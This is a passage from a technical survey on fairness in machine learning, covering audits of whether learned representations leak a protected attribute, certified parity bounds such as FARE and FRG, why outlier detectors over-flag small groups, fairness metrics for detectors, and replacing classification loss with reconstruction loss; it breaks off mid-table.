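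Even the most accurate attacker can miss a large leak. Suppose Z consists only of a person's true income label. In Adult, men are about 85 per cent of high earners and 62 per cent of low earners, so the most accurate attacker guesses "man" for everyone and its accuracy stays at the majority rate of 0.67. But an attacker that guesses "man" for high earners and "woman" for low earners correctly identifies 31.0 per cent of men and 88.7 per cent of women. Its balanced accuracy is 0.60, and the representation allows a parity gap of 19.7 points. Attacker accuracy no higher than the majority rate is therefore necessary for hiding S but not sufficient.

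Another experiment by Klein and Nabi supports this caution. A classifier trained on Adult with their method had a parity gap of 0.13. If the same classifier were used as an attacker to predict sex, its balanced accuracy would be at least 0.565, so the representation did reveal something about sex.

When groups are equal in size, an attacker that scores below chance can still reveal group membership. One of Elazar and Goldberg's attackers predicted gender with only 42.8 per cent accuracy, but reversing all its answers would give 57.2 per cent, so they count the two results as equal leaks. On Adult, where the groups differ in size, reversing the answers of an attacker with 0.62 accuracy would give only 0.38.

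The right baseline also depends on what Z is supposed to reveal. Klein and Nabi tested their method on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, grouped five to a category. The representation should reveal the category and hide the class. They give 1 per cent as the ideal attacker accuracy, and an attacker reaches 16 per cent against their method. But someone who knows a photograph's category can guess its class correctly one time in five. Since their classifier finds the right category 82 per cent of the time, its output alone would let an attacker reach about 16 per cent.

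### From tests to guarantees

A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed. Klein and Nabi consider it impossible to guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker, and test with one trained attacker as a substitute. *FARE* does provide a guarantee against every attacker, for a restricted kind of encoder and a limit on the parity gap. Its encoder gives each person one of a small number of codes, so anyone who knows how the groups are spread over the codes can work out the best possible attack. Take an invented example with three codes:

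| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of group B | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The best attacker guesses "A" for code 1 and "B" for code 3, and either guess for code 2 gives the same balanced accuracy. If it guesses "A" for code 2, it correctly identifies 80 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, a balanced accuracy of 0.55. The largest possible parity gap is twice the best balanced accuracy, minus 1, which here is 0.10. This is LAFTR's bound written in terms of balanced accuracy. A lender that approves codes 1 and 2 would reach this gap, approving 80 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B.

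FARE assigns the codes with a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features. Training favours final branches in which people have similar labels but come from both groups. In one tree with six codes, everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science received the same code.

The true shares are unknown, so FARE estimates them from a sample and calculates upper confidence limits for the effect of group sizes, the mix of groups within each code and the average over all codes. The resulting certificate is an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, on the parity gap of every classifier that uses the codes. It holds if the sample is drawn independently from the population where users will apply the codes, and if the encoder was not trained on the data used to check them. It does not depend on the shape of the distribution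 or on the user's model.

An experiment on census income data, with sex as S, shows how much accuracy a tighter certificate costs. The table gives the most accurate published setting whose certificate stays within each limit:

| Limit on the certificate | Accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 77.3% | 0.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 10 points | 78.6% | 2.9 points | 6.7 points |
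| 20 points | 80.5% | 4.9 points | 19.1 points |
| None | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

The certificate exceeds the measured gap because it allows for sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and because it covers the worst possible classifier instead of one trained to predict income. In a test on the Health data, a small neural network had 79.3 per cent accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points, with a certificate of 39.1 points. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers from several model families on the same codes, half of them to predict S. Some had larger gaps than the network, but all the gaps were below the certificate.

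FRG, the method of Luo and colleagues described earlier, also limits the parity gap of every classifier to a chosen ε, with a chosen failure probability δ. Unlike FARE, it allows encoders with continuous output, so it has to train an attacker instead of reading the best attack from a table of shares. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, FRG uses the fact that the parity gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), so maximising the covariance maximises the gap. In the earlier lending example, the covariance is 0.0325 and the variance is 0.25, which gives the gap of 0.13.

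FRG computes its confidence limit by repeatedly pairing one held-out person from each group, comparing the attacker's predictions for the two, and applying Student's t-test to the differences. This requires independent draws and a large sample. The weakest assumption is still that the attacker is close to the best possible. δ accounts for sampling error but not for patterns the attacker failed to learn, so a stronger attacker could still exceed ε.

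Luo and colleagues also tried a version that limits mutual information without an attacker, but its bound was so loose that predictions from the representations were poor. In their comparison, FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap the user requested. Several other methods exceeded the limit more often when the user's model predicted S than when it predicted the original label.

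A strict limit can leave little useful information in Z. On Adult, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, FRG's representations gave an average AUC of 0.59 for predicting income. More cautious settings lowered the AUC to 0.50, which is chance, with no parity gap. Less cautious settings never produced an encoder that passed the test.

### When a leak is harmless

A data owner might accept some leakage as long as decisions based on Z stay within a set disparity. The bound supports this position, because if no attacker can exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.525, no classifier can have a parity gap above 5 points. But that ceiling must apply to the best possible attacker, and a failed test establishes only a lower limit on that attacker's accuracy. The leaks Elazar and Goldberg found were too large for this defence under a 5-point limit. Their groups were equal in size, so an attacker with 63.1 per cent accuracy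 is itself a classifier with a parity gap of 26 points.

An organisation that makes its own decisions can be less strict, because it can measure their disparity directly. The possibility of a less fair classifier doesn't affect the people being classified, as long as nobody else receives Z and the organisation measures again whenever the classifier, threshold or population changes. If the standard is equalized odds, the organisation has to measure the disparity separately for each true label.

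The defence fails if revealing S is itself harmful. Suppose 5 per cent of group B have a code that nobody in group A has, and the two groups' distributions over the other codes match as closely as possible. The largest parity gap is only 5 percentage points, but anyone who sees that code knows for certain that the person is in group B. A small leak can also greatly affect an outlier detector if it is concentrated among the highest scores.

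### How to audit a representation

These experiments suggest the following procedure for an auditor who has a finished encoder:

1. Freeze the encoder and give the attackers exactly what users will receive. If users can request several noisy copies for the same person, the attackers should average them.
2. Collect data on people who played no part in training the encoder, and divide them into three sets, one to train the attackers, one to choose the best attacker and one for the final measurement. Keep all of a person's records in the same set, or an attacker may succeed by recognising individuals. For parity, keep the population's actual mix of labels within each group. For equalized odds, repeat the audit for each label.
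3. Train new attackers from several model families, such as linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks larger than the original adversary. Give both groups equal total weight, so that the attackers aim for balanced accuracy.
4. Train the same attackers on the original features. If they can't find S there, their failure on Z proves nothing.
5. Test the chosen attacker once on the final set. Report its accuracy beside the majority-guess rate and its balanced accuracy beside 0.5, with a confidence interval. With 1,000 people from each group, the resulting estimate of the parity gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the audit could not reliably tell a gap of 3 points from none.

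## When is an outlier detector unfair to a group?

An outlier detector is unfair to a group if it flags the group's ordinary members more often than those of other groups, or misses a larger share of the group's true outliers. This can happen even if the detector is not given S and trains without labels, so biased labels cannot be the only cause. Detectors learn what is normal from all the data, most of which comes from large groups.

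### Why small groups get high scores

An autoencoder's training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all records. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, split this sum by group:

L = Σ (majority) ‖x − G(x)‖² + Σ (minority) ‖x − G(x)‖²

Here G(x) is the autoencoder's copy of x. A small group contributes few terms to L, so training can lower L more by copying the majority well, even if it copies the minority poorly.

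Suppose a linear autoencoder has to compress two features into one number. The 900 majority records are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), equally often, and the 100 minority records are (0, 1) or (0, −1). If the autoencoder keeps the first feature, it reconstructs the majority records perfectly and each minority record has an error of 1, for a total loss of 100. Keeping the second feature would give a loss of 900, so training keeps the first. If the detector then flags the 5 per cent of records with the largest errors, all 50 come from the minority. Half of the minority is flagged, although none of its members is unusual within the group.

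Shekhar and colleagues simulated this effect with two-dimensional data. They started with groups of equal size and raised the ratio of majority to minority records. As the ratio rose, so did the minority's outlier scores and its flag rate relative to the majority's. One of their synthetic datasets had 2,000 majority and 400 minority records, and about 5 per cent of each group were true outliers. An ordinary autoencoder flagged 2.6 per cent of the majority and 12.8 per cent of the minority. Proxies make this worse because each one is another feature on which the minority looks unusual.

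Reconstruction error can differ between groups even when they are the same size. *The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) found that principal component analysis, which finds the linear compression with the smallest total reconstruction error, reconstructed women's faces worse than men's even when both were sampled equally. In the small example, with 500 records in each group, the total loss is 500 whether the autoencoder keeps the first feature, the second or an even mixture of the two. The mixture would give everyone the same error, but training doesn't favor it because it doesn't lower the total loss.

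A group can have high errors because it shares a compression with others or because its members are hard to compress even separately. To separate these causes, Samadi and colleagues subtract the error the group would have under its own best compression. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) calls the remainder "regret". In the example, one number is enough to copy either group perfectly on its own, so the minority's whole error is regret. Equalising regret does not necessarily equalise flag rates, because a detector scores the full error. A group that is hard to compress would still get more flags.

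### Other causes in the data

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) tested several causes separately in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of outliers, either 5 or 10 per cent. Five features were proxies for the group, five distinguished outliers from normal records, and five were irrelevant. The researchers then changed one property of group B at a time and ran several detectors.

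Two of these detectors do not use reconstruction. Local outlier factor, or LOF, compares how densely records lie around a person with how densely they lie around that person's nearest neighbours. Isolation forest cuts the data at random values of random features and gives high scores to records that only a few cuts can isolate. The results were as follows:

| Change to group B | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
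|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | Flags B less, with more false alarms in A | Flags B much more | Flags B more |
| Fewer outliers | Flags B at more than its base rate | Same | Same |
| Noisier features, with scattered outliers | More false alarms and more missed outliers in B | Same | Same |
| Many small subgroups | Eventually flags nobody in A | Slightly more false alarms in B | Flags B more, with more false alarms |

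Shrinking group B had opposite effects on LOF and isolation forest. B's normal records lay further apart, so a cluster of outliers no longer looked unusual compared with its neighbours, and LOF missed it. Isolation forest applies the same global standard to all records, so it isolated B's sparse members quickly and flagged them.

Noisier features did little harm when the outliers formed a tight cluster, which still stood out, but they made scattered outliers hard to tell apart from normal members of group B. Adding a constant to B's risk-related features, as might happen if police over-recorded one group's arrests, had little effect as long as the proxies kept the two groups well separated.

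FairOD, the fairness-aware autoencoder of Shekhar and colleagues, kept flag rates and detection rates equal across groups when group B shrank. It still produced more false alarms in B when B consisted of many subgroups.

Ding and colleagues argue that groups can differ in these ways naturally, so unfairness is not only the result of faulty data. A broad ethnic category, for example, may contain many distinct communities. LOF behaved much as before when the researchers gave the groups different base rates from the start instead of deleting outliers from B. Because the data were simple and simulated, the study identifies possible causes of unfairness but does not show how common each is in practice. The researchers also used labels to tune the detectors, which helped them rule out poor tuning as a cause, but most users cannot do this.

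*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) gives some idea of how often detectors over-flag groups of real people. It tested 111 labels, such as "beard" and "gray hair", in two collections of photographs of well-known people. The tests used an autoencoder and deep SVDD, a network that learns to map records close to a fixed centre and scores each record by its distance from that centre. In more than 70 per cent of the 222 cases, the flag rates of people with and without the label differed by a factor of less than 1.2. Less than 2 per cent of the groups were treated unfairly every time.

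Most of the unfairness depended on the combination of detector and dataset. On one dataset, the autoencoder flagged people with beards at more than three times the rate of others. Deep SVDD's ratio on the same dataset was 1.27, and both detectors had ratios below 1.1 on the other dataset. A fairness test on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about a detector's fairness on another.

Livanos and Davidson also compared four possible causes of unfairness: poor compression, rarity, irrelevant variation such as different hats, and inaccurate group labels. Each correlated with unfairness. They had expected the last three to act through poor compression, but the results contradicted this.

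Medical detectors show similar differences. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) found that every algorithm it tested was more likely to mark normal tissue as anomalous in older people and rated male brains as more anomalous than female ones. In healthy brains, these biases generally shrank as the algorithms became more accurate.

### Balancing the training data

If small groups suffer because they are small, an obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers. Zhang and Davidson (2021), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, tried this with deep SVDD and an autoencoder, deleting records from the larger group until the two matched:

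| Dataset | Groups | Original training records | Balanced training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 1,480 and 1,210 | 1,210 each |
| CelebA (faces) | Gender | 16,000 and 4,000 | 4,000 each |
| MNIST-USPS (digits) | Source of the image | 6,131 and 658 | 658 each |
| MNIST-Invert (digits) | Original or inverted colours | 6,000 each | 6,000 each |

Balancing the group sizes made both detectors somewhat fairer on COMPAS and CelebA but less fair on MNIST-USPS. Even then, CelebA was the only dataset where the lower flag rate reached 80 per cent of the higher one. The groups in MNIST-Invert were the same size from the start, so a difference in size cannot explain the gap there.

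These results fit the findings of Samadi and colleagues. Making the groups equal in size removes the majority's advantage in the total loss, but it doesn't make the two groups equally easy to compress. Deleting majority records also adds no information about the minority. The test covered only detectors trained on normal records, so balancing might work differently when the training data include outliers.

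### Over-auditing and its effect on later models

Over-flagging a group means investigating more of its innocent members. Wu and colleagues give the example of child welfare, where government records contain more information about families who depend on public services. A detector may treat signs of poverty as signs of danger, which leads to more investigations in poor and minority communities.

An unfair detector also wastes investigators' time. Wu and colleagues ran a detector called MCM on handwritten digits from two sources, treating the smaller source as the protected group. Of its 1,200 flags, 873 were in the protected group, and 639 of those were false alarms, compared with 89 of the 327 flags in the larger group.

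Shekhar and colleagues warn that audit results can also become labels for a supervised model. In the earlier example of 1,000 insurance claims, the detector flagged 30 of 900 majority claims and 20 of 100 minority claims. Suppose that 5 per cent of claims in each group are fraudulent, and that the audits confirm 15 majority frauds and 4 minority frauds. If the insurer records every unflagged claim as honest, the apparent fraud rate is 1.7 per cent for the majority and 4 per cent for the minority. A classifier trained on these labels would rate minority claims as more than twice as risky. The insurer would then audit more minority claims and find more fraud among them, which would seem to confirm the pattern.

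Analysts sometimes delete outliers as errors before training another model. Livanos and Davidson point out that if the detector is biased, the group it flags too often is then under-represented in the remaining data.

### Which criteria work without labels

Statistical parity can be part of a detector's training because it depends only on flags and group membership. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that practitioners and legal frameworks widely use parity when the true labels are unknown. Shekhar and colleagues argue for statistical parity on the basis of luck egalitarianism, a family of theories that say people should not be worse off because of traits they did not choose.

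Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on the true labels, so an unsupervised detector cannot optimise them directly.

The base-rate objection to parity also applies to outlier detection. If fraud is four times as common in one group as in another, equal flag rates will lead auditors to over-audit the group with less fraud or under-audit the group with more. Ding and colleagues argue that unequal flag rates may be appropriate when there is good evidence that base rates differ. Without labels, an auditor cannot directly tell such a difference from bias in the detector, and past audits may not help if auditors used a biased detector to choose whom to audit.

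A simple way to achieve parity is to flag the top 5 per cent of an ordinary detector's scores in each group. This preserves the detector's ranking within each group, but it uses S to make decisions. Shekhar and colleagues note that this is unlawful in many settings, including employment, so they require a detector that needs S only during training. But Ding and colleagues suggest that where groups differ, using S at decision time may be the only way to avoid unequal outcomes.

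### Laziness and group fidelity

As described earlier, a model can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another. If a detector chose the minority's 5 flags at random in the insurance example, it would catch only one in twenty minority frauds on average.

*Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection* (Song, Li and Liu, 2021) describes a detector that flags 5 per cent of each group but finds 5 per cent of the true outliers in one group, which is no better than chance, and 10 per cent in the other.

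Shekhar and colleagues discourage laziness with a substitute for equal opportunity that needs no labels, called group fidelity. It compares the fair detector's ranking within each group with that of the base detector, the same model trained without any fairness measure. For each group, they calculate:

DCG = Σ (2^b(x) − 1) / log₂(1 + rank(x))

Here b(x) is the base detector's score for a person and rank(x) is that person's position in the fair detector's ranking of the group. Dividing by the value for the base detector's own ranking gives 1 if the rankings match.

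The formula gives most weight to the top of the list, where the flagged people are. Suppose three people have base scores of 3, 1 and 0. Swapping the top two lowers the result from 1 to 0.71, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.98. The researchers combine the groups' results with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. Results of 1 and 0.5 give 0.67, so a high result for one group can't make up for a low result for the other.

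Group fidelity assumes that the base detector ranks people well within each group. This is least likely to hold for a minority that the detector reconstructs poorly. In the example with two features, every minority record has an error of 1, so the base ranking of that group contains no information to preserve. On a dataset of tweets that Shekhar and colleagues used, the base detector's AUC for finding abusive messages was 0.57 in the majority and 0.55 in the minority. Both are close to chance, so copying those rankings would preserve little of value. Song and colleagues add that staying close to the base ranking may prevent a fair detector from being more accurate than the base detector.

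Even perfect rankings don't guarantee equal opportunity when base rates differ. Suppose 5 per cent of the majority and 20 per cent of the minority are true outliers, and the detector flags the top 5 per cent of each group. It finds every outlier in the majority but only a quarter of those in the minority.

### Why flagged cases misstate the base rates

Organisations may want to use audited cases to learn how common fraud is in each group. Shekhar and colleagues prove that this fails in at least one group if the detector satisfies parity and is better than random selection. Here, a detector is better than random if its precision, the share of flagged people who are true outliers, is higher than the base rate of the whole population.

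These invented figures again involve 1,000 insurance claims:

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Base rate | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Flagged claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% | 38% |

Since both groups have a flag rate of 5 per cent, the majority makes up 90 per cent of the flagged claims, just as it makes up 90 per cent of all claims. The overall precision and the overall base rate are therefore averages with the same weights:

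precision: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%

base rate: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

The detector is better than random, so the first average must exceed the second. This could not happen if precision were no higher than the base rate in either group. Precision must therefore be higher than the base rate in at least one group, and audits of the flagged claims overstate how common fraud is in that group.

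The error can reverse the comparison between groups. Fraud is four times as common in the minority, but among audited claims it looks twice as common in the majority, because the detector selected the minority's five claims no better than chance. Shekhar and colleagues show that even audits that preserved the true ratio of one to four would overstate the base rate in both groups.

The proof depends on parity. Suppose a detector instead flags 20 majority and 30 minority claims, choosing at random within each group. On average it finds 1 fraud among the majority claims and 6 among the minority claims, so its precision in each group equals that group's base rate. Its overall precision is still 14 per cent, more than twice the population's base rate, because most of the claims it flags come from the group with the higher fraud rate.

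### How to measure unfairness

Researchers use several measures, which differ in what they compare and whether they need labels:

| Measure | What it compares | Value if equal | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-rate ratio | The groups' flag rates | 1 | No |
| Wasserstein distance | The groups' whole distributions of scores | 0 | No |
| F_Rank | The mix of groups among the highest scores and in the whole dataset | 0 | No |
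| AUC ratio or gap | How well the detector ranks people within each group | 1 or 0 | Yes |
| AP ratio | The same, with more weight on the top of the ranking | 1 | Yes |
| Ratios of detection rates, false alarm rates or precision | The accuracy of the flags in each group | 1 | Yes |

Shekhar and colleagues define the flag-rate ratio as the majority's flag rate divided by the minority's. Zhang and Davidson always divide the lower rate by the higher, so the result lies between 0 and 1. They require a ratio of at least 0.8, following the 80% rule advocated by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In the insurance example with 30 and 20 flags, their ratio is 3.3/20, or about 0.17. If base rates differ, Ding and colleagues recommend dividing the flag-rate ratio by the base-rate ratio, but this requires labels.

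A fixed cut-off can mislead when a group is small. Suppose a detector flags 50 of the 1,000 claims at random, favouring neither group. It satisfies the 80% rule only if 5 or 6 of the flags fall on the minority, so it fails about 65% of the time by chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls hand-picked thresholds arbitrary and proposes a statistical test that accounts for group size.

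The ratio also depends on where the user sets the threshold, and it ignores how far scores fall above or below that threshold. Zhang and Davidson illustrate this with two models that score 27 men and 27 women. Each model flags eight people, two of one sex and six of the other, so both have a ratio of one third. But across the whole range, Model B's scores are much more strongly related to sex. The Wasserstein distance, applied earlier to representations, can also compare the two groups' scores. It is 1.37 for Model A and about twice that for Model B.

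This distance needs no threshold, but it depends on the scale of the scores. If a detector doubled all its scores, the distance would double while the flags stayed the same, so comparisons between detectors need a common scale. As with representations, the distance can also be small when the gap in decisions is large.

F_Rank, a measure from Song and colleagues, compares the mix of groups among the highest outlier scores with the mix in the whole dataset. The comparison is made for the top 5 per cent of scores, the top 6 per cent, and so on up to 20 per cent, each time using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. F_Rank is the largest of these divergences. For example, if 30 majority and 20 minority members are flagged at one step, and the dataset is 90 per cent majority, the divergence at that step is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

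Shekhar and colleagues compare the groups' AUCs by dividing the majority's by the minority's, while Song and colleagues subtract the lowest group AUC from the highest. Shekhar and colleagues also compare average precision (AP). To calculate a group's AP, they find the share of true outliers among the people ranked at least as high as each true outlier, then average these shares.

None of these measures is enough alone. If a detector added 10 to every minority score, each group's AUC would stay the same, but the minority might receive all the flags. A detector with an AUC of 0.5 in both groups would have a perfect AUC ratio but be no better than chance. A fair comparison therefore needs the groups' flag rates, their separate AUCs, and the overall AUC.

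## How is the classification loss replaced with a reconstruction loss?

Most of the fair encoders in the earlier sections use a label to learn what to keep, but an outlier detector has no label. Shekhar and colleagues adapted two of these methods, LFR and the adversarial method of Beutel and colleagues, by dropping the label loss and using reconstruction error to keep the representation informative. This substitution changes which information the encoder keeps, and it can raise the outlier scores of the group that the method should protect.

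### The substitution in LFR and ARL

LFR normally minimises a weighted sum of a parity term Lz, a reconstruction term Lx and a label term Ly. Without labels, Ly disappears:

L = Az·Lz + Ax·Lx

Az sets the weight on parity, and Ax sets the weight on accurate reconstruction. The prototypes no longer need label predictions. The reconstruction loss, Lx, is now the only term that penalizes the collapse described earlier, in which everyone gets the same prototype memberships.

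The adversarial version, ARL, puts a decoder where the classifier was. If L_R is the reconstruction error, L_S the adversary's log loss and μ the step size, the updates are:

encoder parameters ← encoder parameters − μ(∇L_R − λ∇L_S)

decoder parameters ← decoder parameters − μ∇L_R

The adversary's own update is the same as before.

λ now balances hiding S against copying the data well. The result is close to the model of Edwards and Storkey with its prediction weight γ set to 0. Shekhar and colleagues included ARL partly as a stand-in for the detector of Zhang and Davidson, whose code was unavailable. That detector trains an adversary alongside the deep SVDD loss instead of a reconstruction error.

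A fixed formula can replace the adversary here too. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adds an MMD penalty to the loss of a variational autoencoder that compresses each person's features to one number.

The outlier score can come from a separate model instead of from the reconstruction error in these losses. In the experiments of Shekhar and colleagues, LFR or ARL first transforms the data. The base detector, an autoencoder, then trains on the transformed data, and its reconstruction error is the outlier score.

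### A complete adversarial autoencoder

*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* gives a full example of an encoder that needs no labels. It has an encoder e, a decoder d and an adversary h, which gives each person a probability ŝ of belonging to group 1. For n people, the two losses are:

L_act = (1/n) Σ ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

L_adv = (1/n) Σ [s ln ŝ + (1 − s) ln(1 − ŝ)]

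L_adv is the negative of the adversary's log loss. The encoder and decoder minimize L_act + αL_adv and the adversary maximizes it, as in the minimax game of Edwards and Storkey. After training, the data owner can release either the code e(X) or the decoded data d(e(X)). The decoded data has the same columns as the original data.

The paper objects to this loss mainly because nobody can know in advance what α should be. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose 80 per cent of people belong to a majority with the value 0 on a single feature, and 20 per cent belong to a minority with the value 3. If the encoder gives the groups different codes, the decoder can reproduce every value exactly and the adversary can identify everyone's group, so both terms are 0. If the encoder gives everyone the same code, the decoder has to output one value for all, and the best choice is the average, 0.6,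 with a mean squared error of 1.44. The adversary can then use only the group sizes, and its log loss is 0.500.

The total loss with a shared code is therefore 1.44 − 0.500α, which is below 0 only if α is greater than 2.88. The encoder hides nothing when α is below this threshold and everything when α is above it. The threshold also depends on the feature's units. Using units a tenth of the size changes the values to 0 and 30 and raises the threshold to 288.

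The paper replaces this choice with a limit on the adversary's performance, such as 60 per cent accuracy at predicting gender from a loan application. Among the encoders that meet the limit, it looks for the one with the lowest reconstruction error. Two devices help training get there. "Dampening" multiplies the adversary's influence on the encoder by

δ = max(0, accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

where g is the larger group's share of the batch. If the adversary does no better than guessing, δ is 0 and the encoder only learns to copy. As δ approaches 1, the adversary's own updates shrink, which gives the encoder time to respond. "Stacking" freezes a trained encoder and trains another on its output, so information that an earlier encoder has destroyed cannot return.

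One experiment hid whether a film review was positive or negative, and another hid which handwritten digits were 8s. New attackers, trained after the encoder was finished, had these accuracies:

| Encoder | Reviews, linear attacker | Reviews, neural network | Digits, linear attacker | Digits, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 79% | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| Ordinary training, linear adversary | 62% | 65% | 92% | 95% |
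| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 53% | 53% | 91% | 93% |
| Guessing the larger group | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

Each additional encoder increased the reconstruction error. After masking, one 8 was decoded as a 3 and another as a 6, so the decoder had replaced their telltale strokes with ordinary ones.

The paper also tested a task without labels, clustering the reviews into 20 topics. Before masking, some topics were really opinions, with typical words such as "worst", "waste" and "bad". After masking, few such words remained among the largest topics.

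### What reconstruction keeps

The labels determine which information a classifier's encoder needs to keep. If a postcode adds little to a prediction of repayment, the encoder can discard it with little increase in the classification loss. When an autoencoder discards a feature, its reconstruction loss increases with whatever variation in that feature it cannot rebuild from the others, whether or not that variation has anything to do with fraud.

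The reconstruction loss favours common differences over rare ones. For example, suppose two yes-or-no features are coded 1 and 0, and neither can be predicted from the rest of the data. If half of all people have the first feature, dropping it adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. If the second is a warning sign that only 1 per cent of people have, dropping it adds 0.0099, about 25 times less. Rescaling the features to equal variance removes this difference, but it gives the encoder no information about which feature is relevant to fraud.

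The reconstruction term especially favours keeping proxies in the code, because several features tend to correlate with the same protected attribute. If ten features correlate with age, a single number in the code that approximates age helps the decoder reconstruct all ten. The reconstruction term therefore rewards the encoder for keeping age in the code, which the adversary or the parity term penalises.

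Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, found information about a protected trait in the reconstruction error itself. They used self-organizing maps, which arrange many prototypes on a square grid. Training uses no labels. For each record, it finds the nearest prototype and moves that prototype and its neighbours on the grid towards the record. The researchers then described each person by the position of the nearest prototype and the distance to it, which is the map's reconstruction error before squaring.

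They trained maps on answers to 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey, leaving out the respondents' ages. The distance still correlated with age, from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. These are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 if the rankings are the same. In American census data, the correlation was 0.83 for age and 0.69 for income, even though they had first removed every column whose correlation with the withheld trait exceeded 0.3. An outlier detector that used this distance as its score would sort people partly by age.

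Bingham and colleagues also prove how a score's correlation with group membership relates to the gap between two groups' average scores. If the score has standard deviation σ and correlation r with membership of a group that makes up a share p of the population, the averages differ by |r|σ/√(p(1 − p)). For a 20 per cent minority, a correlation of 0.4 puts the averages one standard deviation apart.

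The other methods they tested, including autoencoders, had correlations of at most 0.44. But that comparison used the autoencoders' codes, not their reconstruction errors, so it doesn't show whether those errors also follow age. The maps were also unusual. The Canadian one had about 48 prototypes per respondent, and its correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.62 when the researchers lowered the learning rate. The experiment shows that a withheld trait can dominate an unsupervised error score, but the effect may be weaker in a typical detector.

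### Why hiding the group raises the minority's error

In the example with values 0 and 3, an ordinary autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructs every value perfectly, so both groups have an error of 0. With masking, the decoder outputs 0.6 for everyone, which is wrong by 0.6 for the majority and by 2.4 for the minority. The squared errors are 0.36 and 5.76. If these errors are the outlier scores, every member of the minority ranks above every member of the majority, so a detector that flags the top 5 per cent flags only minority members.

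The same conflict arises whenever the groups' features have different distributions. The following derivation does not come from the cited papers. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the majority and the minority, and P₀ and P₁ the distributions of their features. Suppose Z has the same distribution in both groups and the decoder receives only Z. Then the copies also have the same distribution, Q, in both groups.

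Let W(P, Q) be the quadratic Wasserstein distance, the square root of the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn P into Q. (The version used earlier in connection with adversaries averages the distances without squaring them.) Replacing a group's records with their copies is one way of moving its distribution to Q, so the group's mean error is at least the square of that distance:

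mean error ≥ p₀W(P₀, Q)² + p₁W(P₁, Q)²

Write W for the distance between P₀ and P₁. By the triangle inequality, the two distances to Q add up to at least W. If the distance from P₀ to Q is a, the right-hand side is therefore at least p₀a² + p₁(W − a)² for any a up to W, and it is larger still beyond that. This expression is smallest at a = p₁W, which gives:

mean error ≥ p₀p₁W²

In the example, the bound is 0.8 × 0.2 × 9 = 1.44, which equals the error of the shared copy at 0.6. An encoder that reaches the minimum places the copies closer to the majority, because the majority contributes more terms to the average. The majority's mean error is then p₁²W² and the minority's is p₀²W². The minority's error is therefore (p₀/p₁)² times the majority's, which is 16 times for an 80–20 split and 81 times for a 90–10 split.

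A copy at 1.5, halfway between the groups, would treat everyone equally, with an error of 2.25 each. But the mean error would be 56 per cent higher than at 0.6, so training to minimise the reconstruction loss moves away from 1.5.

Weaker masking doesn't change the ratio between the two groups' errors in this example. If the encoder may leave a gap of 1.5 between the groups' copies, it minimizes the reconstruction loss by copying the majority as 0.3 and the minority as 1.8. The errors are then 0.09 for the majority and 1.44 for the minority, which is still 16 times as large.

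The score may also lose its information about individuals. Suppose people's values vary around 0 in the majority and around 3 in the minority, with the same spread, and the encoder has access to each person's group. The way to give both groups' copies the same distribution with the least average squared error is to add 0.6 to every majority value and subtract 2.4 from every minority value. Every majority member then has a squared error of 0.36 and every minority member 5.76, however ordinary or extreme they are within their group, so a score based on this error shows only which group a person belongs to.

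Supervised learning has a similar problem. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) looks for the most accurate predictions whose distribution is the same in both groups, with the group as one of the inputs. The extra error from this constraint makes the predictions less accurate, whereas in outlier detection, extra error can cause a person to be flagged as an outlier.

The earlier proof that any decision based only on Z satisfies parity still holds, but it doesn't cover the reconstruction error. That error compares the copy with the original features, which still reveal the group.

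### Four ways to compute the score

A detector can avoid the problem by computing its score differently. The three main alternatives to using the masked autoencoder's own error are running a second detector on Z, running it on the decoded data, and giving the decoder each person's group.

To compare them, add a warning sign to the example. It has the value 0 for ordinary people and 2 for a few outliers in each group, too few to affect the averages noticeably. The result depends on whether the code includes this sign. For the second detector, the score below is the squared distance from the average record:

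| Outlier score | Warning sign in code? | Ordinary majority | Majority outlier | Ordinary minority | Minority outlier | Group needed at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder's error | No | 0.36 | 4.36 | 5.76 | 9.76 | No |
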